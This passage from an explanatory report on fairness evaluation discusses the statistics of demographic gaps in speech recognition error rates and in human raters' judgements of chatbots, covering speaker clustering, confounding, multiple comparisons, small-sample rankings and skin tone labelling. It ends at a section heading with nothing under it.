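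However, Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained one speech model six times, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the training examples. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 percentage points between runs, although the 95% confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Other systems may vary by a different amount, but a rise of 0.9 points in a single run is weak evidence that removing two layers harms Black speakers. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers, the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

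### Why speakers matter more than recordings

Fair-Speech has 26,471 recordings from 593 speakers, or about 45 recordings per speaker. The number of speakers matters more for a claim about the population, because one person's recordings resemble each other. A recogniser that makes errors on someone's accent in one command will probably make errors on it in that person's other commands.

Suppose a group has 35 speakers who record 45 commands each. Error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 points, and between one speaker's commands with a standard deviation of 30 points. An evaluator who treats the 1,575 recordings as independent will calculate a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of √((15² + 30²) ÷ 1,575) = 0.8 points. The true standard error is √((15² + 30² ÷ 45) ÷ 35) = 2.6 points, about three times as large. Doubling the number of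 speakers would cut it to 1.9 points, but doubling the commands per speaker would barely reduce it.

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, used simulations to measure how often an analysis that ignores who is speaking finds a difference between groups that isn't there. They gave two groups the same true error rate, with 100 speakers and 5,000 recordings in each. When speakers varied a lot, this analysis found a statistically significant difference 42.6% of the time. An analysis that allowed for differences between speakers did so 5.2% of the time, close to the 5% expected with a 95% confidence interval.

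The same thing happened with LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. When Liu and colleagues did not account for differences between speakers, the error rate was significantly lower for men than for women in one test set, with 40 speakers, and significantly higher in another, with 33. Neither gap was significant once they allowed for those differences.

Their method is a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which Veliche and colleagues later used on Fair-Speech. A Poisson distribution describes counts, in this case the number of errors in a command. For command j by speaker i, the model is:

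log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors

The group effect is the same for everyone with a given label. The speaker effect is how far one person's error rate departs from the group's typical rate, and these departures are assumed to be normally distributed around zero. Because the equation uses logarithms, the difference between two group effects gives a ratio of error rates, such as the 1.39 that Veliche and colleagues report for men compared with women.

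The last term can adjust for other labels. Veliche and colleagues say their approach accounts for confounding factors, but they describe fitting the model with one demographic label at a time plus the speaker effect, and they name no other factors. So the ratio of 1.39 doesn't appear to be adjusted for differences in ethnicity between the men and the women. They also fitted the regression only to results from one of Meta's own recognisers, trained on social media videos, so we can't tell from it which of Whisper's gaps are significant.

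The regression can also disagree with the plain error rates. With Meta's recogniser, Hispanic speakers had a higher error rate than Black speakers, 5.09% against 4.9%, but the regression estimated the Hispanic rate at only 0.54 times the Black rate. One likely reason is that a few speakers with very high error rates can raise a group's overall rate, while the regression describes a typical speaker. If nine speakers have an error rate of 2% and a tenth has 50%, the group's overall rate is 6.8%. That is higher than in a group where everyone has 5%, even though most speakers in the first group have a lower error rate. An evaluator should report both figures when they differ this much.

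### How many speakers a comparison needs

The sample size formula follows from the standard error of a gap. Suppose two groups have n speakers each, and speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The variance of each group's average is then σ² ÷ n. The gap is the difference between the two averages, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 2σ² ÷ n, and its standard error is σ × √(2 ÷ n).

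In a two-sided test with 95% confidence, the evaluator reports a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ, that gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2 ÷ n)

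Solving this for n, with a gap of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, gives the earlier figure of about 35 speakers per group. A one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction, so 1.64 replaces 1.96 and the number needed per group falls to about 28. Herron and colleagues call their test one-sided, but their figure of 35 is the result for a two-sided test.

The two-sided test is usually the safer choice. A one-sided test is justified only if the evaluator decided in advance which group might do worse and has no interest in the opposite result. Someone who tested Whisper large-v2 only for a higher error rate among non-native speakers would have missed the gap in Fair-Speech, where native speakers had the higher error rate.

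Halving a gap quadruples the number of speakers needed to detect it. Assuming the same standard deviation, an evaluator would need about 650 speakers in each group to detect the 2.3-point gap between native and non-native speakers. Fair-Speech has 482 native and 111 non-native speakers. A more accurate recogniser's performance would probably vary less between speakers, so the evaluator would need fewer of them.

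Recording more speakers reduces the role of chance, but it can't correct for a sample that differs from the population. Meta's *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains*, the web page for the data, states that a vendor collected the data and that it excludes speakers in Illinois, Texas and Washington. Suppose people who have had trouble with voice assistants are less willing to record commands for one, and that more Black people than White people have had such trouble. The gap among the volunteers would then be smaller than the gap in the population, and the confidence interval wouldn't account for the difference.

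Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that when selection into a dataset is biased, neither a simple comparison of groups nor a more elaborate adjustment is valid without assumptions about how people came to be in the data. Evidence from other samples helps in interpreting a gap. Koenecke's study of five commercial speech recognisers, which used interviews instead of voice commands, found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, so the gap for Black speakers is not peculiar to Fair-Speech. Its size does vary by place, though, and Herron and colleagues note that Black speakers from Rochester, New York, in Koenecke's data had error rates comparable to those of White speakers.

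### A gender gap that comes from ethnicity

The men's and women's recordings in Fair-Speech differ in ethnic makeup as well as gender. Veliche and colleagues point out that among Black speakers, men made many more of the recordings than women did, while among Asian speakers, women made many more.

An invented example shows what this can do. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, whatever their gender. If 45% of the men and 18% of the women are Black, and everyone says the same number of words, the error rates are:

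- men: 45% × 10% + 55% × 4% = 6.7%
- women: 18% × 10% + 82% × 4% = 5.1%

The recogniser appears to be 1.6 points worse for men, although it works as well for Black men as for Black women, and as well for other men as for other women.

The simplest remedy is matching. The evaluator compares Black men with Black women, and other men with other women, and finds no gap in either comparison. A regression that includes ethnicity as well as gender can do something similar. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, a nuisance factor raised errors by about 11% and affected 90% of one group's recordings but 10% of the other's. The analysis produced a false alarm 83.3% of the time when it left the factor out and 5.1% of the time when it included it.

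Pfohl and colleagues use weighting instead. In the invented example, the evaluator would weight all the speakers, men and women together, so that Black speakers count for 45% of the total, as they do among the men. The weighted error rate is 6.7%, the same as the men's, so the difference in ethnicity fully explains the men's result. If the men's rate had been 8%, the remaining 1.3 points would need another explanation.

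All three methods can adjust only for what the dataset records. Herron and colleagues give the example of a sample in which one in 20 men but one in 100 women has Parkinson's disease, which can make speech harder to recognise. If nobody asked about Parkinson's, matching on age and ethnicity wouldn't remove its effect on the gender gap.

### The 2026 reanalysis of Fair-Speech

In May 2026, Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-Speech with Whisper-medium and two recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0, an older speech model. They calculated an error rate for each speaker before averaging across groups, so that people who had recorded more didn't count for more.

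Without any matching, Herron and colleagues got results similar to those of Veliche and colleagues. Men had much higher error rates than women, and native English speakers did slightly worse than average, while speakers of several other languages did significantly better. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group. Herron and colleagues took the age result as a warning sign, because voices change very little in middle age. A large difference between two middle-aged groups suggests that the groups differ in something besides age.

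They then compared groups that differed in only one label. To study gender, for example, they compared men and women of the same age group, ethnicity, income band and first language. Age no longer had a significant effect. Neither did gender. Women had much higher error rates than men in some matched groups and much lower ones in others. Only ethnicity still made a significant difference. Black speakers had above-average error rates whatever their other labels, and White speakers had below-average ones.

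To examine the native-speaker result, Herron and colleagues stopped matching on age, gender and income, which left more people in each group. They divided only the native English speakers by ethnicity, because nearly all the speakers of each of the other major languages belonged to a single ethnic group, such as Asian for Mandarin. All three recognisers had higher error rates for Black native speakers than for any other group. Among the other groups, error rates were not consistently higher or lower for native speakers. The recognisers had seemed to do worse on native speakers because the native group included so many Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues likewise attribute the result to ethnicity.

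The original figures for Whisper large-v2 support this explanation. Speakers who weren't Black had an average error rate of about 4%. If all the Black speakers had English as their first language, and the model otherwise recognised native and non-native speakers equally well, the error rate would be about 6% for native speakers and 4% for non-native speakers. That would account for about 2 points of the 2.3-point gap between native and non-native speakers.

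Ethnicity alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Whisper large-v2's error rates on Fair-Speech, which are 7.91% for men and 3.86% for women. If every Black speaker in the dataset were a man, and gender made no difference within ethnic groups, the rates would be about 7.6% and 4%. The actual gap is larger, even though some of the Black speakers are women. The recogniser may do worse on Black men than on Black women, or a few men with extreme error rates may raise the men's average.

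Herron and colleagues removed such extreme speakers because they thought these speakers' results probably reflected individual quirks. This may be one reason their gender gap disappeared. If the recogniser really does work badly for the removed speakers, the analysis also removed part of what it was meant to measure.

Matching also leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes a real gap harder to detect. Herron and colleagues conclude that they can "reasonably rule out" broad effects of age, gender and income. A non-significant result justifies this conclusion only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters.

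It is also unclear how the reanalysis identified individual speakers. Meta describes the participants as "de-identified with unique numbers", but the public files have no speaker identifiers. If the reanalysis treated everyone with the same labels as one speaker, as Herron, Rossato and colleagues did elsewhere, some of its speakers are really several people.

The result for Black speakers is much more secure than the result for gender. The gap remained after the matching, it appeared with all three recognisers in the reanalysis and all nine that Ginjala and colleagues tested, and Koenecke found a similar gap in different recordings.

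### Intersectional groups run out of people

To match participants on every label, evaluators have to divide them into intersectional groups, which get smaller with each label added. Fair-Speech has 124 White speakers. If the labels were unrelated, about 67 of them would be women, 15 would be women aged 46 to 65, and three would be women of that age whose first language isn't English. The two genders, four age groups, seven ethnicities, three income bands and two language groups make 336 possible combinations, so the full dataset averages fewer than two speakers per combination.

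Dataset creators can reduce the problem by recruiting similar numbers of people for each combination of two labels, such as Asian women and White women, as Wang and colleagues aimed to do in FairLENS. If every ethnic group has the same proportion of women, ethnicity can't produce a false gender gap. The overall average then describes the balanced sample rather than the population, so evaluators have to reweight the results to estimate how well a recogniser works for the public.

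Even this is limited by the number of speakers. The largest part of FairLENS has 911, and its two sexes, three age groups, four races and five accents allow 120 combinations, so each has fewer than eight speakers on average.

Small groups often produce the most extreme results by chance. Suppose a recogniser has a true error rate of 8% for each of 50 intersectional groups of ten speakers, and individual speakers' rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of each group's average is 6 ÷ √10 = 1.9 points. On average, the worst of the 50 groups will have a measured error rate of about 12% and the best about 4%. An evaluator who published only these two results would report a gap of more than 8 points where none exists.

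This is a reason to be cautious about one of Herron and colleagues' findings. Whisper's error rate was highest for an intersectional group of Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders, although it was lower for Pacific Islanders as a whole than for Black speakers. Fair-Speech has only 22 Pacific Islanders, so the intersectional group must be even smaller.

Herron and colleagues used the sample size formula to decide which groups were large enough to report. But if evaluators put the measured gap into the formula, the most extreme groups need the fewest people. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a gap of 10 points requires 35 speakers per group, while a gap of 30 points requires only four. Herron and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the risk of a wrong conclusion. Evaluators could test the gap better by choosing the worst group from one set of speakers and then measuring its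 error rate on new speakers.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Testing many pairs of groups causes a similar problem. Veliche and colleagues made 32 comparisons: 21 between ethnic groups, six between age groups, three between income bands, and one each for gender and first language. If there were no true differences, 95% confidence intervals would wrongly indicate a difference in 5% of comparisons, or 1.6 of the 32 on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. They aren't fully independent, because the same speakers appear in several of them, but the risk is still considerable.

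Veliche and colleagues found significant differences in 16 of the 32 comparisons and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value would have to be below about 0.16%. Judging by the width of the published intervals, about 11 of the 16 differences would pass, including the gender difference and all six between Black speakers and another ethnic group. The native-speaker difference and two of the three age differences would not.

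This correction is strict and will miss some real gaps. Evaluators screening for possible problems may prefer a looser one, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance also reduces the risk of false alarms and leaves more statistical power for each comparison. Correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't remove confounding, so the gender difference could pass the strictest test and still be partly due to ethnicity.

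### Does the characteristic cause the gap?

A speech recogniser receives only sound, so ethnicity can affect its error rate only through something in the recording. Pfohl and colleagues reason similarly about models that make predictions about people. They assume that the groups differ in some unrecorded factor, such as living conditions, and don't treat group membership itself as a direct cause of anything in the data.

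A gap in error rates between groups doesn't necessarily mean that a better model was possible. Suppose a model predicts whether people have a disease from their age alone. In both groups, the disease affects 5% of people under 50 and 40% of older people. The best guess for everyone is "no disease", which is wrong for 5% of the younger people and 40% of the older ones. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B are under 50, the error rate is 12% for A and 26% for B. No model using only age could have a lower error rate for either group.

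Comparing people of the same age makes that gap disappear. Pfohl and colleagues tried the same approach on US census data, with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Variables other than race and ethnicity explained much of the performance gap between groups for income, but generally not for insurance.

This defence is less convincing for speech recognition. The human transcripts that Meta checked in Fair-Speech had an error rate of 1.47%. That figure isn't broken down by ethnicity, but it suggests people can understand nearly all the recordings. A recogniser that gets 8% or 10% of Black speakers' words wrong therefore probably has room to improve.

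A gap can also disappear after an adjustment even when the model is at fault. Suppose a developer trained a speech recogniser on very little African American English, and it makes many errors on anyone who speaks that dialect. If an evaluator compares only people who speak the same dialect, the gap between Black and White speakers may vanish, even though the developer could have prevented those errors by collecting more African American English speech. Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlled comparisons can't always distinguish a poorly trained model from one that does as well as the data allow.

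What to hold constant therefore depends on the question. The uneven mix of men and women in Fair-Speech's ethnic groups is an accident of recruitment, so an evaluator should adjust for it. Dialect may be the reason Black users get worse service. A developer looking for the cause should measure dialect's effect, while a regulator comparing the service that Black and White users receive should not adjust for it. Noise and poor microphones raise the same issue. Herron and colleagues discarded the noisiest recordings, which helps to isolate the effect of people's voices but makes the test less realistic if some groups more often have to use a recogniser in noisy places.

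Wording is another possible cause, because the speakers in Fair-Speech chose their own words. One person might have asked for a well-known song and another for an obscure artist with an unusual name. Ginjala and colleagues mistakenly state that everyone read the same sentences, and conclude that only the sound of the recordings or the models themselves can explain the gaps. Herron and colleagues checked how many of each speaker's words were missing from an English dictionary and found little variation between groups, but this is a crude measure of how hard a command is to recognise.

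Koenecke's study dealt with wording more directly, by comparing recordings of identical phrases. The gap between Black and White speakers remained, which points to pronunciation or sound quality. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a numerical summary of each sentence's content to their regression. If the gap remains after that, the words alone don't explain it.

Neither method identifies which feature of the sound causes the gap, and the ethnicity label is little help. In its 2023 work on speech recognition, Meta found that self-identified ethnicity was a poor indicator of accent or of how speakers varied. Herron and colleagues suggest using synthetic voices to produce pairs of recordings that differ in only one feature, such as accent. This would be much closer to a true experiment than any comparison between volunteers. The result would apply to real speakers only if the synthetic accents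 were accurate, which evaluators would have to check against recordings of real people.

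## How much does a rater's group say about the rater's judgements?

Researchers have found that some groups of raters judge chatbots' answers differently from others. Most of these gaps are small compared with the differences between people in the same group, but even a small gap can change which model ranks first.

### How four studies labelled their raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. The participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

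Participants described their ethnicity in their own words, because no list of categories would suit people from so many countries. The researchers had to sort the 264 different descriptions into groups before they could compare anything. They first used GPT-4-turbo, but it made mistakes, such as classifying people who had written "American" as white. Two of the researchers then checked its work, using the ethnicity in people's Prolific profiles where there was one. They agreed on 94% of cases and settled the other 20 by discussion. If someone had written only "American" and had no ethnicity in their profile, the researchers recorded "Prefer not to say", although the person had answered the question. The grouped labels therefore partly reflect the researchers' judgement, but the researchers published the original descriptions, so other people can group them differently.

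Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans for *DICES Dataset* (2023) to judge the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it. Each rater judged all 350 and gave their age group, gender and ethnicity only afterwards. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men and five of the 62 women. Some of those removed may have been careless, but a man who sincerely thought every conversation was safe would also have given them all the same label.

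*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific (2026), describes HUMAINE, a much larger study of 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The 22 groups overlap because each is defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics.

For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 people in five countries chose among four answers at a time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also provides a smaller set of raters for each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But "ethnicity" means something different in each country. In France it means whether someone is an immigrant, in Italy it means whether they are a foreign national, and in Brazil the categories include White, Black and Brown. A gap in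 choices between ethnic groups in France therefore can't confirm or contradict one in Brazil.

| Dataset | Raters | Ethnicity label | Do different people judge the same outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Free text, grouped by the researchers | Rarely; people hold their own conversations |
| DICES (350 conversations) | 104 after removals | Five groups | Yes, all of them |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | Four groups in each country | Rarely; people hold their own conversations |
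| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Different categories in each country | Sometimes; at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts |

### Where the groups differed

In HUMAINE, age made the most difference to model rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

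Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings in PRISM varied by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But rankings also changed a great deal when the researchers drew random samples of 100 participants, so chance may strongly affect a regional ranking based on a few hundred people or fewer.

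DICES has even fewer people in each group: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Aroyo and colleagues compared how much the members of each group agreed with one another. Latino raters agreed significantly more than the other groups by one measure, but by two others, white raters agreed more and multiracial raters less. A reader who saw only one measure could be misled about which group agreed most.

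The raters' majority judgement also differed from the label given by the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority of raters considered it safe. Age, gender and ethnicity labels don't record professional experience in safety.

### What a small average difference looks like

Suppose two groups of equal size rate how harmful an answer is on a scale from 1 to 100. Group A's average is 50 and group B's is 56. Within each group, ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, so the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations.

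The distributions of the two groups' ratings overlap by 88%. Each group's average is 3 points from the overall average of 53, so the variance between groups is 3² = 9. The variance within them is 20² = 400, so the label explains 9 ÷ 409 = 2.2% of the total variance. Someone who guessed 53 for every rater would typically be wrong by 20.2 points. Guessing the average of each rater's group would reduce that to 20.

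If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from B gives the higher rating about 58% of the time. With no difference between the groups, it would be 50%. In general, if the averages differ by d standard deviations, the label explains d² ÷ (d² + 4) of the variance:

| Difference between averages, in standard deviations | Variance the label explains | Chance that a random member of the higher group gives the higher rating |
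|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 64% |
| 1 | 20% | 76% |

### How much the labels explain in practice

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten sets of ratings on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Everything the datasets recorded about the raters, which sometimes included their attitudes and habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in each set. The same kind of information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

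These percentages slightly understate the role of the labels, because the total variance includes differences between the texts. In POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, raters' characteristics explained 2.9% of the variance and the texts explained about 29%. If we leave out the differences between texts, raters' characteristics explain 2.9 ÷ 71 = 4.1% of what remains. Part of the rest is inconsistency, since the same person may rate the same comment differently on another day, and no label could explain that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines the human ratings that developers use to train models, reports that raters' characteristics did not predict how inconsistent raters were in PRISM or a second dataset.

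Some earlier studies found clear effects of age, gender or race, including one that used POPQUORN. In that dataset, 262 raters judged about 50 comments each, and treating one person's ratings as independent can make a group effect appear where there is none. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for each rater's general tendency to be harsh or lenient and found no overall effect of any demographic label, either in POPQUORN or in a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 raters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender on how people labelled tweets once the analysis allowed for differences among raters and among tweets.

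This doesn't prove that the groups have identical averages, because the method Maurer and colleagues used is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero. They also found more specific effects. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. An evaluator who compared only the average rating of each age group could miss this. However, the effects varied considerably between datasets, so a pattern in one may not hold in another.

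Another test is whether software can predict someone's ratings better if it knows their group. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on ratings from 2,614 people in five datasets. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings it had already seen. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. For people it had not seen, the demographic labels made almost no difference.

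The labels mainly helped with people whose combination of answers was unique. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and she rates everything harshly, the model can use her labels to identify her. It then learns how she rates without learning anything about Hispanic women as a group.

In an earlier experiment, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, 2023) used a program to predict how 5,002 people rated toxic comments. They added people's real demographic groups to the program, then replaced these with random groups of similar size. The program did about as well with the random groups. But it had also learned from each person's other ratings, so the experiment shows only that the labels didn't improve predictions already based on those ratings. The labels might still be of some use on their own.

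Country also explained little in a survey by Zhang and colleagues, who asked 3,000 people in each of five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast. The researchers picked answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. The same values distinguish countries well in the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion and abortion. So a label that predicts people's politics may do little to predict which travel advice they prefer.

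Raters can disagree only about the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues had models generate four answers to the same request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. An evaluation that used such sets could show no difference between religious and secular raters because most sets had no traditional answer for them to choose.

### The ecological fallacy

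Inferring an individual's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. In the classic example, the sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950 that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely than other people to be able to read. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) give the example that white raters are more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this doesn't mean that any particular white rater will. In the invented example above, group B finds the answer more harmful than group A does, yet 44% of the people in B rate it below the overall average of 53. Assuming that a member of B would rate it above average would therefore be wrong almost half the time.

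Researchers risk the same mistake when they ask a language model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Black woman would, and treat its answer as hers. When Hu and Collier gave GPT-4 each rater's characteristics along with the text, its predictions improved in only one of four datasets. Newer models may use the information better, but they can't get much from labels that explain so little of raters' judgements.

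### When a small difference changes the result

An evaluator who only wants a verdict on a model may not need to predict individuals' scores, and a small difference in group averages can change the verdict. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example counts an answer as harmful if most raters score it above 53. 56% of people in group B score it that high, compared with 44% in group A. The answer would therefore count as harmful by group B's scores but not by group A's, even though the label explains only 2.2% of the variance.

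The difference is proportionally larger for extreme ratings. About 2.3% of group A and 4.5% of group B would rate the answer above 90, so the share who find it seriously harmful would be nearly twice as high in B.

The choice of raters can also affect which model a developer selects. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with the American participants in PRISM, repeatedly drawing a group of people and choosing the model that group rated highest on average. Models chosen from the ratings of 100 men tended to be worse for everyone else than models chosen from the ratings of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. When the raters were 100 white people, the average result was slightly better for the whole population but worse for non-white people.

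Small group differences can matter, but they are harder to measure than large ones. With 22 raters per group, as in DICES, the 95% confidence interval for the share of a group who call one conversation unsafe is about 20 percentage points either way, so an evaluator couldn't tell 44% from 56%.

### Did Magistral really do better with younger people?

HUMAINE's age result is a good case to test. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Each comparison involved two of the 28 models, so a model appeared in an average of about 130 to 190 comparisons per group. If we ignore ties, the 95% confidence interval for a model's win rate within one group is 7 to 9 percentage points either way. Petrova and colleagues also used the ages of people recruited for the ethnic and political groups, which makes the estimates more precise. But even three times as much data would leave an interval of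 4 or 5 points either way.

That could easily cover several places in the ranking. If the top five models won 60%, 59%, 58%, 57% and 56% of their comparisons, a model that fell from 60% to 55.5% would go from first to fifth. Petrova and colleagues report that in the overall ranking, the intervals for Magistral and the models ranked nearest to it overlapped closely. Magistral's exact ranks among younger and older Americans are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The finding that age affects the rankings is more convincing, because Magistral fell in both countries and the average shift for age was about twice as large as for ethnicity or politics.

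It is less clear whether age itself was the reason. Participants chose their own topics, and Petrova and colleagues adjusted for ethnicity and politics but not for topic. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel, and some models' ranks depended heavily on the type of conversation. Magistral might do equally well with young and old people who ask the same question. Some people also took part more than once, but the analysis has no term for the individual rater, so its intervals may be too narrow.

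Rankings for the smaller ethnic groups need even more caution. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of the HUMAINE data and compares 15 models. The largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes. The smallest cast 1,392, or about 13 for each pair of models. If 52% of a group preferred one model, most voters in a sample of 13 would favour the other about 44% of the time.

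### What "older users prefer model X" needs behind it

A claim that older people prefer model X has to name the alternative and include a comparison with younger people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the oldest participants in HUMAINE, but it also ranked first overall, so its popularity wasn't limited to older people. The evaluator should report the share of each age group that preferred X to a named rival, with a confidence interval for the difference between groups that accounts for repeated votes from the same person.

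A model can rank first even if most people don't prefer it. Kirk and colleagues estimated that Americans would choose the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time if they saw it alongside three others.

Both age groups should also judge answers to the same prompts, or the analysis should adjust for topic. If the groups' ratings differ only because one group judged answers about travel and the other judged answers about elections, the result describes those topics rather than the age groups, and redesigning the product for older people would not address the cause.

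The older raters also have to resemble older users. Zhang and colleagues found that many people over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call, which often left their work late or unfinished. Those who finished were probably more comfortable with computers than other people their age.

Finally, HUMAINE ranks 28 models in each of 22 groups, for a total of 616 ranks, so the evaluator should check any striking result with new raters. If the difference appears again, the evaluator could write that "54% of participants over 55 preferred X to Y, compared with 48% of those under 35". But 46% of the older participants did not prefer X, so a company shouldn't switch all its older customers to X without asking them.

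## Would labels from observers, software or instruments do better?

Evaluators who don't want to rely on people's own answers can ask an observer to assign a label, predict one with software, or measure the voice or image directly. They can also look for badly served people without using demographic groups at all. Which method works best depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Method | Question it suits best |
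|---|---|
| Self-reported label | Does the system work less well for people who identify as Black? |
| Observed label | Does it work less well for people whom strangers take to be Black? |
| Inferred label | Is there probably a racial gap among people nobody asked? |
| Direct measure, such as skin colour or dialect | Which features of the voice or image go with more errors? |
| Search for clusters | Does the system fail a group that nobody thought to check? |

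### Labels from observers

Observed labels make the most sense when appearance itself affects the outcome. Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts accepted guests of some races less often, and hosts can react only to the race they perceive. An outside research partner therefore recorded the perceived race of some of Airbnb's users, who could opt out (Bogen, 2024, *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*).

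An observer's label can substitute for self-report only to the extent that how people look matches how they identify. The match is close for most Black and White Americans but poor for many other people. Bogen cites healthcare research in which observers' labels differed from self-reported ones up to 66% of the time.

Observers' mistakes can also hide a disparity. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) found that child welfare investigators regularly recorded a different race from the one children reported for themselves. Earlier research had found that Black children were more likely to go into foster care than White children with the same risk of future maltreatment. The investigators' mistakes hid about 24% of the unwarranted disparity.

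Agreement between observers doesn't solve this problem, since five annotators may all label a man Hispanic although he identifies as Black.

### Skin tone

Evaluators of face detectors often ask observers to rate skin tone instead of race. Gender Shades did this with photographs of members of parliament because skin tone varies so much within racial categories. It used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. Annotators for the first version of Casual Conversations used the same scale. For the second version, annotators also used the ten-tone Monk scale, developed by Ellis Monk, an expert in social perception and inequality.

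An annotator using the Monk scale compares the skin of the person in a photograph with ten colour samples, but the same face looks darker in a dim room than in sunlight. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) introduced a set of 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people in different conditions, so that annotators could practise giving the same person the same rating. Ellis Monk, who created the scale, approved the reference rating for each person.

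Trained annotators often choose different skin tones for the same person. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol, with instructions not to infer skin tone from race or lighting. When several of them rated the same 1,000 people, they chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time but were within one tone 88% of the time. An evaluator can therefore safely compare people rated 1 to 3 with people rated 8 to 10, but not people rated 4 with people rated 5.

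The same annotators had an intraclass correlation of 0.939, which looks much better than 38.8% partly because the researchers had chosen 100 people for each of the ten tones. The correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people photographed, so it is higher when their tones vary more. Tones spread evenly from 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, so a correlation of 0.939 implies that disagreement between annotators adds about 0.54. If the tones were spread evenly from 4 to 6, their variance would be only 0.67, and the same disagreement would give a correlation of 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.54) = 0.55.

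An instrument held against the skin avoids the problem of lighting. It measures lightness (L*, from 0 to 100) and yellowness (b*), which researchers often combine into a single angle:

individual typology angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*)

Skin with a lightness of 60 and a yellowness of 18 has an angle of about 29 degrees, and skin with a lightness of 35 and a yellowness of 15 has one of −45 degrees. Lower angles mean darker skin. But people who send in photographs from home rarely own such an instrument. A face detector also receives only the photograph, so the brightness of the face in the image may predict failures better than the skin's true colour.

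### Predicting race from a surname and an address

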